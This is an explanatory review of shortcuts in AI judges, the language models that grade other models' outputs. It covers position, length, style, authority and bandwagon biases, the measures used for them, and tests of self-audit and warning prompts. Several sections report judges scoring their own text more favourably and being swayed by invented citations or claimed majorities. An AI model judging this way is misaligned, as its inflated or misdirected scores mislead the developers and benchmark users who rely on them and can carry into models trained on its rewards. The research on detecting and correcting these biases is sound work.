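# Self-reflection and debate as ways for AI judges to find and correct their own shortcuts

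## The shortcuts AI judges take and how they are measured

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades what other models write. LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer written prompts. To use one as a judge, a developer writes a prompt that includes a question and one or more responses, describes what a good response looks like, and asks the model to give a score or pick the better response. Most papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge".

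Developers use AI judges because many of the tasks people now give models have no answer key. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a travel blog post, and human graders are slow and expensive. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models, therefore often rely on an AI judge to pick the winner. Developers can also use the judge's scores as rewards when training a new model, which pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly. A fault in the judge can put the wrong model at the top of a leaderboard or carry over into the new model.

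*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave AI judges much of their credibility. It compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But raw agreement overstates a judge's skill, because two graders who are guessing will sometimes agree. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the questions from the 2023 paper and corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect agreement. A judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

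### Scoring one response or comparing two

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes several formats for judging. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response by itself. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses and names the better one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks a whole set of responses.

Comparison works well when responses are close in quality. A judge may give two good summaries the same 8 out of 10 and still be able to pick one when it sees them together. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. Scoring twenty responses to a question takes 20 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 190. Scores and comparisons also do not always agree. Li and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores one response 5 and another 4, then fails to prefer the higher-scoring one when it compares them directly. Pairwise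 verdicts can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

Scoring has its own weakness, leniency. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students, then had each model check all the feedback. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Overall accuracy hides this leniency when most feedback is correct. If 90% is correct, a judge with those two rates is right about 89% of the time, even though it accepts most of the wrong feedback.

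A judge that sees one response at a time cannot favour the one that comes first, but the order of the criteria in its scoring rubric can still affect its scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed which response scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. Most research on shortcuts nevertheless uses pairwise judging, where it is easy to change one thing and see whether the winner changes.

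### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut, which the papers also call a bias or a heuristic, is a feature that influences a judge's verdict although it has nothing to do with quality. It is hard to tell whether a feature is unrelated to quality, because the same feature can be a shortcut in one pair of responses and a good reason for the verdict in another.

An obvious shortcut is to prefer the longer answer. An answer to a question about resetting a router may be longer because it includes two steps that the other leaves out, in which case the judge is right to prefer it, or because it repeats itself. A single verdict for the longer answer doesn't show whether the judge was responding to quality or length, so a researcher has to separate the two.

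*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of answer pairs to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. The first set paired a base answer of 64 words on average with an expansion of 178 words that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The second paired a full answer of 485 words with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary, so the longer text was more complete. A judge that follows length alone should pick the longer text in both sets, while one that follows quality should pick it only in the second and should call a tie or lean towards the shorter text in the first.

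It is harder to tell whether a preference for formatting is a shortcut. Many models write in markdown, a notation that displays as headings, bullet points and bold type, and readers may find that easier to use. Soumik showed two human readers 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. They chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human readers. The evidence is thin, since Soumik was one of the two readers and they agreed on only 53% of cases, but a gap of up to 40 points is hard to attribute to the small sample.

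The preference also varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4's was total on mathematics and factual questions and absent on creative writing. Headings and lists probably help with a calculation more than with a story, so some of what researchers count as style bias may be the judge giving too much weight to a legitimate cue.

Six shortcuts come up again and again in the literature.

| Shortcut | What the judge does | Example |
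|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Prefers a response because of its place in the prompt | Essay A wins when it comes first; essay B wins when B comes first |
| Verbosity bias (length bias) | Prefers the longer response when the extra length adds nothing | "As geography students will know, the capital is Paris" beats "Paris" |
| Style bias | Prefers a response for its formatting when the content is the same | Four plain sentences lose to the same four as bullet points |
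| Authority bias | Trusts a response more because it cites a source, whatever the source is worth | A wrong sum wins with a reference to a textbook that does not exist |
| Bandwagon bias | Sides with a supposed majority | A line in the prompt that 90% of people prefer response 1 tips the verdict |
| Self-preference | Scores its own output, or that of its model family, higher than the quality warrants | A model gives its own summary 9 when the other judges give it 7 |

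### Three measures

The **consistency rate** is the share of verdicts that stay the same after a change that should not matter:

CR = (1/N) Σ 1[y = y_modified]

Here N is the number of pairs, y is the judge's verdict on the original pair, and y_modified is its verdict after the change. The bracket equals 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge compares 20 pairs, then compares them again with the two responses in each pair swapped, and picks the same winner in 14. Its consistency rate is 14/20, or 0.70. The measure needs no answer key, so researchers can apply it to any set of pairs. It does not show the direction of the judge's bias, and some of the six changed verdicts may be random, because verdicts also vary between two runs of the same prompt.

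The **signed bias score** recovers the direction. It needs pairs that deserve a tie, such as the same text with and without markdown:

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers non-target)

The target is the version with the feature being tested. If a judge sees 50 such pairs and picks markdown on 30, prose on 10 and a tie on 10, then b = 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. The score runs from −1 to +1. A score of zero is ambiguous because a judge can get it by calling every pair a tie or by picking markdown on 25 pairs and prose on the other 25, and in the second case all 50 verdicts are wrong.

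**Accuracy under a cue** is for pairs with a known right answer. The researcher adds a misleading feature to the wrong response, or to the prompt, and counts how often the judge still gets it right:

Acc_cue = (1/N) Σ 1[y_cue = r]

In this formula, y_cue is the verdict with the cue present and r is the correct verdict. Suppose a judge is right on 32 of 40 pairs, but only on 24 after a researcher adds an invented citation to every wrong response. The citation has lowered the judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points, from 0.80 to 0.60. This measure is the closest to what a user of the judge cares about, but it is also the hardest to set up because someone must know the correct verdicts in advance.

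### MT-Bench and CALM

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues named position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference (which they called "self-enhancement bias") as problems for AI judges. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight areas, including writing, role-play, mathematics and coding. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and an early version of Claude on 23.8%. When the order changed the verdict, the judges mostly chose the first answer.

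Claude favoured an answer's label as well as its position, which explains part of its result. The prompt labelled the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and when the researchers changed those labels, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested verbosity bias on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding anything, and the reworded items were pasted in front of the originals. Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The paper left open whether judges favour their own answers. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited. Self-preference is also hard to test because it is difficult to rewrite one model's answer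 in another model's style without changing its quality, which remains a problem for this research.

A year later, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned such one-off tests into a general procedure called CALM. A language model makes a small change to a response or to the judge's instructions, such as lengthening an answer, adding a made-up book reference, or inserting a sentence about what most people think. The change must be noticeable but must not affect whether the response is correct. The judge gives its verdict with and without the change, and any difference counts as bias.

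CALM covers twelve biases, including all those in the table above except style. It also tests whether a judge reacts to the names of famous models, irrelevant details, an emotional tone, or the mention of a writer's identity. The remaining three tests check whether a judge overlooks faulty reasoning behind a correct result, changes its verdict when told to reason step by step, or marks an answer differently after learning that someone has revised it. Ye and colleagues call their main measure the "robustness rate", which is the same as the consistency rate defined here. They use "consistency rate" to mean the agreement between two runs of an unchanged prompt.

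Ye and colleagues tested six judge models, none of which is still current. On pairs drawn from user-preference data, the consistency rate after a change of order ranged from 0.566 for ChatGPT to 0.832 for Claude 3.5. With a false majority opinion in the prompt, it ranged from 0.610 to 0.791, and Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate. The size of the supposed majority hardly mattered. With fake authority, the rate ranged from 0.662 to 0.865, and an invented book or quotation affected verdicts more than an invented web address did. Padding had a smaller effect, with rates of 0.884 and above, but this was measured on factual questions where one answer was clearly better, and Ye and colleagues suspect that shortcuts affect verdicts less when the gap in quality is wide. The finding that a judge can resist one shortcut and fall for another has held up better than the particular numbers.

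### How large the shortcuts are in newer judges

In April 2026, Soumik published new measurements, taken from runs between April and June 2025, as the starting point for a comparison of nine ways to correct judges. Five judges compared pairs of texts built on 50 questions from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each question yielded one pair per shortcut, and the correct verdict on each of these pairs was a tie. To test for position bias, the two texts were identical. To test for style bias, the judges saw each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first text would not be mistaken for a preference for markdown. The 25 pairs with a shortened answer were additional.

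| Judge | Style bias (b) | Verbosity bias (b) | Accuracy when the longer answer is more complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.96 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five.

Style stands out because four of the five judges leaned heavily towards markdown, and they come from three different companies, so the bias is not specific to one developer. The older literature has surprisingly little on it. The judges differed more on verbosity. When they took a side, the two Gemini models and Llama chose the padded answer well over half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly the other way. All five recognised a more complete answer. Llama did so reliably but also gave credit for filler, so its +0.44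 does not mean that it cannot tell completeness from padding at all.

With only fifty pairs, a score near zero has a standard error of about 0.14. Claude's −0.12 and GPT-4o's −0.04 are therefore compatible with no bias in either direction, but +0.40 and +0.44 are too large to be explained by chance. Another concern is that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the filler, and padding written by people may look different.

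Norman and colleagues report much less length bias. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011. But they used real MT-Bench pairs, in which the responses differ in content as well as length, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of padding as Soumik's pairs do. It also cannot be converted into a signed bias score. The safer reading is that length seldom decides between two ordinary responses, but that padding still sways some judges when it is the only difference.

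### Why position effects differ so much from test to test

The position score of 0.04 came from an easy test, because a judge that receives the same text twice can notice that the texts are the same. Soumik attributes the score to better training since the early studies, but Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that their judges always called a tie on identical answers, even though the same judges often changed their verdicts on answers that were only similar.

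Soumik's own results on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench support the same conclusion. GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% when it was asked once to 21% when it was asked in both orders and every disagreement was counted as a tie. The share rose from 4% to 17% for Llama and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik distinguishes position bias, a consistent preference for one position, from position sensitivity, a tendency to change the verdict when the order changes. A judge can have considerable position sensitivity but little position bias.

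Some judges also favor one position. Norman and colleagues had judges compare MT-Bench responses in both orders and measured how far the first-placed response's share of wins strayed from one half, |P(A) − 0.5|. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost balanced, at 0.002 and 0.008. GPT-4o scored 0.045, Llama 3.3-70B 0.057 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125. The largest value in the study was 0.192, for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. If there are no ties, doubling these values gives the size of the signed bias score. For Flash that is 0.25, at least six times what the same model showed on identical texts.

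Newer models are not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 0.083, which is worse than GPT-4o from 2024. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models with built-in reasoning would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

The same judge can behave quite differently on different tasks, so a developer who tests it on chat answers learns little about how it will treat summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test on chat responses. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it compared texts from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Order affected its choice in 908 comparisons, and it chose whichever text came second in both orders in 794 of them and whichever came first in just one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second text on SummEval, in 273 of 329 such comparisons,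 but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the response that came first won most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

Models also show an order effect when they choose between people. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two candidates in decisions such as promotions, university places and loans. Most models tended to favour the candidate listed first when the outcome was good for the person chosen.

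**The gap in quality.** *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of earlier work, describes position bias as strongest when two responses are close in quality. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared responses from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Both judges chose the stronger model's response in all ten repeat runs in either order, so the experiment left near-ties largely untested.

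*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tests four judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with an objectively correct answer. When swapping the order didn't change the verdict, the judges agreed with the answer key on 60% to 69% of pairs. When it did, their first verdict agreed with the key on 47% to 51%. This is close to chance, so the order could decide the verdict. Order tends to matter more when the gap in quality is small, except when the texts are identical and the judge can call a tie. The hard cases are different texts of about equal quality, which are common in benchmarks that compare two good models.

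**The number of options.** Order effects grow as judges compare more answers. When Ye and colleagues gave their judges three or four answers instead of two, most consistency rates fell below 0.5. Chance explains some of that drop, since a judge that picks at random repeats its choice half the time with two answers and only a quarter of the time with four.

Work on tasks other than judging shows the same pattern. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) found that position consistency in film recommendations fell from 0.67 with 10 candidates to 0.55 with 20 and 0.47 with 30. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested up to 160 options and found that choices drifted towards the start of the list as it grew, although the right answers were spread evenly. This matters for developers who have a judge pick the best of many drafts in a single prompt.

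Some evidence is more encouraging. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four-option exam questions to models of very different sizes and moved the correct answer through all four positions. Depending on the position, accuracy varied by up to 56.9 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and by 2.2 to 8.1 points for GPT-5.2. Asking a model to think step by step usually reduced this variation, and position barely affected DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode.

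The benefit was smaller outside English, where GPT-5.2 still showed a spread of 20.8 points on Chinese questions. Exam questions also have a right answer, which a strong model often knows before it looks at the options, while a judge comparing two decent essays has no such answer to rely on. That may be why size and reasoning seem to help so much on exam questions, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 still favour one side as judges.

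### Self-preference in a study of merchant risk

The newest detailed figures on self-preference come from *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa's research group. Five models explained which kinds of merchant carry a low or high risk of fraud, refunds and legal trouble. The models then scored all the explanations, including their own, from 0 to 10 on accuracy, quality of reasoning, consistency, completeness and practical use. Each model scored each explanation ten times to average out random variation.

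The researchers had no perfect score to compare with, so they used the other judges' scores. A model's self-evaluation bias is the score it gives its own text minus the average score the other four models give the same text. If a model gives itself 9.0 and the others average 8.3, its bias is +0.7. The average excludes the model's own score because including it would bring the average closer to that score.

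Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.77), Grok 4 (+0.71) and Perplexity Sonar (+0.21) rated themselves more favorably than their peers did, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet (−0.31) and GPT-5.1 (−0.33) rated themselves more harshly. Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' names with labels such as "Expert 1". The deviations shrank by 25.8% on average but kept their direction, so the name on the text accounts for only part of the effect. A judge may also respond to its own writing style or share the views that went into the text.

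Twenty-six payments specialists also scored the explanations. The AI judges scored them 0.46 points higher than the specialists on average, and GPT-5.1 and Claude, the two that marked their own explanations down, came closest to the human scores. A negative figure may therefore reflect strict marking more than a bias against the judge's own text, and a lenient judge would get a positive figure without favoring its own text. Separating the two effects requires checking how the same judge scores other models' work. The study also covers one narrow subject, with one set of explanations per model, so the order of the five models may not carry over to other tasks.

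AI judges may overrate or underrate their own answers. Results from Ye and colleagues showed signs of this in 2024. Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 while other models gave them 6.58, and ChatGPT gave its own answers 5.21 while other models gave them 5.72. Their error rate measures the size of this gap but not its direction, so the two models seemed to have the same bias to different degrees. Subtracting a fixed amount from every model's scores for its own answers would increase the bias of models that already underrate themselves.

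### Four views and three disputed questions

Researchers agree that AI judges take shortcuts but disagree about the remedy. Some think a judge can correct itself if it is warned about the shortcut beforehand or criticises its own verdict in a second pass. Others would have a different model do this, because they think a judge is bad at finding its own faults. A third group wants judges to debate before they decide, so that they can challenge weak reasons. A fourth has little faith in any kind of reflection and would design the test so that the shortcut can't affect the result, for example by showing every pair in both orders. The disagreement is about whether a judge can identify what influenced its verdict, whether debate corrects shortcuts or spreads them between judges, and whether a better bias score means better judging.

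## The view that a judge can correct itself

The simplest proposal is to let the judge correct itself. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, a paper from the bank Capital One, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in detail from three premises: large models have already learned what the common biases are, they do not apply what they have learned by default when they judge, and a prompt can make them apply it.

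Few people would dispute that models know about the biases. A current chatbot can explain reasonably well why a judge might prefer long answers. But a judge that knows about a bias in general may not notice it in a particular verdict. Yin and colleagues hypothesize that it can.

There is more evidence that judges don't use this knowledge. The ordinary judging prompt in their experiments already includes an instruction to avoid bias and be as objective as possible, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 pairs in which that answer came with invented academic references.

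The main dispute is over whether a more specific prompt would be enough. If it is, the remedy needs no training and no second model, and a developer who discovers a new shortcut only has to describe it in the prompt.

### The objection that models cannot correct their own reasoning

The best-known evidence against self-correction is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems, and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on mathematics but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

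Reviewing did help when the researchers used the answer key to stop it as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5 then scored 89.7% on the everyday questions. Without the key, it could not identify which answers were already right, and on mathematics it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

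Those models are long out of date, but the objection still applies to AI judges. In a self-audit, a model has to find a mistake it has just made, and it is unclear why it would have made the mistake if it could recognise it.

Yin and colleagues reply that a bias is a preference, not a missing ability. A model that gets a sum wrong may lack the skill to get it right, and reviewing its answer does not supply that skill. But a judge that picks a wrong answer because it sounds confident may already know the right one, in which case it only has to stop rewarding the confident tone. For example, one pair of answers in their tests is about what happens to hair and fingernails after death. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one calls it an indisputable fact that they keep growing.

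Huang and colleagues allowed for this reply by limiting their claim to reasoning. They pointed to earlier work in which self-correction had changed the style of responses or made them safer. They suggested that a model may be able to recognize inappropriate responses even if it has difficulty finding errors in its reasoning.

But the reply only works when the judge can tell which answer is better. If two solutions to a hard problem reach different results and the judge cannot solve the problem, removing its preference for the longer solution leaves it guessing. The experiments by Yin and colleagues probably include both errors where the judge could have recognized the better answer and errors where it could not, but they do not report how accurate each judge was on the same pairs without the misleading feature. The 106 wrong verdicts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common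 false beliefs, so Claude might have got some of them wrong even without the citations.

Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look useful. In one experiment, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that it had to use all of them. The review prompt made this clear, and coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt included the requirement, coverage was 81.8% before the review and 75.1% after it. A fair test of self-correction therefore has to give the model the same information in the first prompt as in the review prompt. For a judge, this means comparing a self-audit with a warning about the same bias given before the verdict.

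### How the warning and the self-audit work

Yin and colleagues tested both. Their bias warning, which they call "bias-aware prompting", adds a few lines to the judge's instructions. These lines name and describe the bias and explain why the feature it favours is not evidence of quality. For verbosity, the prompt warns the judge about a tendency to favour longer answers, points out that more steps do not make an answer more correct, and tells it to look only at the final result. The judge then gives its verdict in a single pass.

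The self-audit, or "self-debiasing", takes more work:

1. The judge compares the two answers under the ordinary prompt and names the winner. The prompt forbids any explanation.
2. The same model receives the question, both answers and the verdict, together with a definition of the bias. Acting as a critic, it reasons step by step about whether the bias affected the verdict and ends with "yes" or "no". The prompt tells it to answer "no" if the evidence is unclear.
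3. The judge sees everything again, including its first verdict and the critique, and makes a final choice. The prompt describes the critique as a reference, so the judge is free to ignore it.

The critic receives the two answers and the judge's choice, but not the reasons for that choice. It has to infer from the answers whether a shortcut could explain it.

The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and Gemma 4 26B A4B, a smaller open model from Google. The researchers tested each judge for seven biases, mostly with 500 items per bias. They took the test sets for position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias (a preference for pleasant or encouraging language) from earlier work, and built the sets for authority, confidence and formatting bias themselves.

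In the new sets, another model rewrote both answers in each pair to make the wrong one more attractive and the right one less so, without changing the content. One question is how many fruits George has in total if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears. The right answer, 490, appears in plain text, while the wrong answer, 290, has headings, typeset equations and a box around the result. The researchers checked 50 rewritten examples for each new bias by hand and found that they read naturally and kept their factual content.

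### Results for the three judges

The self-audit improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except position bias in gpt-oss-120b. The table gives accuracy under a cue for verbosity, and the consistency rate after a change of order for position.

| Judge | Test | Ordinary prompt | Bias warning | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.986 |
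| gpt-oss-120b | Verbosity | 0.950 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Verbosity | 0.764 | 0.754 | 0.916 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Position | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.918 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Position | 0.800 | 0.839 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Position | 0.837 | 0.864 | 0.878 |

The count of 20 out of 21 overstates the benefit of the self-audit because some of the gains were tiny. Claude's score for confidence bias rose from 0.990 to 0.994, a difference of two verdicts in 500. The gains were largest where a judge had been weak. For example, the self-audit removed almost two-thirds of Gemma's errors on verbosity. The average gain across all 21 combinations was 4.6 percentage points.

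The warning was less dependable. It raised the score in 13 combinations, lowered it in seven and left one unchanged. The average gain was 3.4 points, but most of that came from authority bias. For the other six biases, the warning raised scores by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the self-audit. All three judges did slightly worse on formatting when warned about it.

Claude's consistency on position fell from 0.874 to 0.856 with the warning. The wording may be part of the reason, because it tells the judge that it may favour the first response and should reconsider the second if it notices itself leaning that way. Norman and colleagues had found Claude Opus 4.6 almost evenly balanced between the two positions on chat responses, and a push towards the second response doesn't help a judge that has no lean towards the first. However, the drop is only nine pairs in 500, so it could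 also be due to chance, as could the drop for gpt-oss-120b after a self-audit.

Position bias is hard for a judge to detect in itself, because the critic is given only one verdict and would need a second, with the responses in reverse order, to tell whether position mattered. Two of the three judges still became more consistent, perhaps because the critique led them to analyze the responses more closely.

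The self-audit beat the warning in 15 of the 21 combinations, so its advantage does not come only from telling the judge about the bias. That answers the complaint about poor first prompts. Huang and colleagues also asked researchers to compare self-correction with methods that use the same amount of computing, and here the evidence is weaker. A self-audit takes three calls to the model, while the ordinary prompt and the warning take one each. Yin and colleagues did not test how the judge performs with three calls and no mention of bias.

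Some of the gain may come from letting the judge reason in writing. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges that reason before giving a verdict seem better at disregarding the length and order of responses. The ordinary prompt forbids an explanation, so the judge first reasons in writing during the critique. A developer could get part of the benefit by asking for reasons the first time. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare the self-audit with a second review of the answers whose prompt doesn't mention bias.

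### Why the warning did better on invented citations

All three judges were weakest on authority bias, which was also where the warning worked best. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.788 to 0.844 with a self-audit and to 0.906 with a warning. Gemma's rose from 0.510 to 0.656 with a self-audit and to 0.748 with a warning. For gpt-oss-120b, the self-audit and the warning gave almost the same accuracy, 0.824 and 0.828.

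Yin and colleagues counted how many of Claude's wrong verdicts each method repaired. The counts can be checked against the accuracies:

- Under the ordinary prompt, Claude was right on 394 of 500 pairs (0.788) and wrong on 106.
- The self-audit fixed 28 of the 106. That makes 394 + 28 = 422 right verdicts, or 0.844, which matches the reported accuracy. No right verdict became wrong.
- The warning fixed 62 of the 106. That would make 456 right verdicts, or 0.912, but the reported 0.906 is 453. The warning must therefore have turned about three right verdicts into wrong ones.

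The self-audit did no damage here, but it left almost three-quarters of the errors in place. This was usually because the critic identified the citation as invented and the claim as false but still found no bias in the verdict.

One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed. The correct answer, worded with some hesitation, was that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The other was that Wakefield documented a link. Claude, as the judge, chose the wrong answer. In its critique, it noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing. But it also found that the chosen answer responded more directly to the question, so Claude might have picked it for its relevance rather than its air of authority. It concluded that there was no bias and did not change its verdict.

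The critic was asked the wrong question, because a verdict can be mistaken without being biased and the prompt asked only about bias. The prompt also told the critic to answer "no" in doubtful cases, and the reason behind a one-word verdict is nearly always doubtful. A warning avoids this problem because the judge is told that citations prove nothing before it gives a verdict, and never has to work out the reasons for its own choice. Asking the critic whether the verdict is correct might fix more errors, but it would also bring back the problem Huang and colleagues found, in which models change right answers to wrong ones.

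There is also reason for caution about the warning's success, because the wrong answer in the authority set always has the citations and the right answer is always plain. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on this set but would be useless for marking academic work. The warning also states that a casual answer without sources may still be right, which fairly describes the right answers the researchers made. The set has no pairs in which the right answer has the citation, so the low number of broken verdicts does not rule out overcorrection.

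Related work has found overcorrection. *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, presented by Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues at a workshop in October 2025, tested six models that wrote a tentative answer and then switched to the role of a critical evaluator. The critiques improved truthfulness by 6.12% but worsened performance on a test of bias detection by 6.10%, because the models abandoned conclusions that the context supported in favor of neutral ones. The models were answering questions, not judging pairs, but a judge that became too suspicious of citations would make the same kind of mistake.

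### When the critic does not know which bias to look for

A developer rarely knows in advance which shortcut will affect a verdict, so Yin and colleagues tried two other versions of the self-audit on Claude Opus 4.6. In the general version, the critic checks whether any systematic bias influenced the verdict. In the list version, it gets definitions of all seven biases but is not told which one is being tested.

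| Bias | Ordinary prompt | Bias named | List of seven | No bias named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.948 |
| Position | 0.874 | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.932 |
| Bandwagon | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.944 | 0.954 |
| Sentiment | 0.864 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Authority | 0.788 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| Confidence | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Formatting | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

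Yin and colleagues conclude that a general critique is nearly as effective as one that names the bias. That is true of position and sentiment, where the general critique did slightly better, but it overstates how well the general critique works on verbosity and authority. On verbosity, naming the bias added 23 correct verdicts in 500, and the general critique added four. Averaged over the seven biases, the gain was 3.1 points with the bias named, 2.1 with the list and 1.8 with no bias named.

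Small differences in the table mean little. With the same judge and the same test, Claude's position score after a self-audit with the bias named is 0.926 here and 0.918 in the main results. In a similar comparison, it made almost no difference whether the critic thought the verdict was its own or another model's. That result is more relevant to the case for outside auditors.

The list is probably the best choice for a developer who does not know which biases to expect. It kept nearly all the gain on verbosity and all of it on authority, the two biases where the general critique did poorly. It also lowered the bandwagon score by a point, and the researchers tested it on only one judge.

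They also tried only one main wording of each prompt, and older work suggests that wording can matter a lot. In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini to reconsider its answers to medical exam questions. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 63.7% when the prompt asked for critical reflection, but fell to 52.5% when it asked the model to check whether the answer was wrong. The critical-reflection prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 55.6% to 43.4%. Wording also mattered outside reasoning tasks. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed its translations for offensive content, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on the prompt.

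Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. Even so, the gains from Yin and colleagues' prompts may not carry over to a fourth judge.

### Reflection in reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and in this reasoning trace it often reconsiders earlier steps, so it might catch its own shortcuts without being asked. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with three ordinary models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

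Reasoning alone did not stop the judges from being misled. On one set of preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 chose the response marked as preferred in the data 73% of the time, but only 37% of the time after the researchers added a false claim that most people favoured the other response. Its reasoning traces often began with an independent assessment and then moved towards the supposed majority. The reasoning models were less affected on factual questions, where they could check the answer.

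Wang and colleagues then tried a reflection prompt, which tells the judge to reflect on its reasoning, check whether it is biased, and adjust if so. The prompt names no particular bias. The researchers put it in the judge's standing instructions, so the judge did not write a separate critique or give a second verdict. In that respect, the prompt is closer to a very general warning than to the self-audit of Yin and colleagues.

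They compared the prompt with two alternatives: instructions that name four biases, and five worked examples of unbiased judging for each bias. The tests used preference pairs and ten-option chemistry questions, with cues that always supported a wrong answer. These are the average accuracies of the five judges:

| Test | No cue | Cue | Cue and reflection prompt | Cue and named biases | Cue and worked examples |
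|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, preference pairs | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| False majority, chemistry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Fake authority, preference pairs | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Fake authority, chemistry | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

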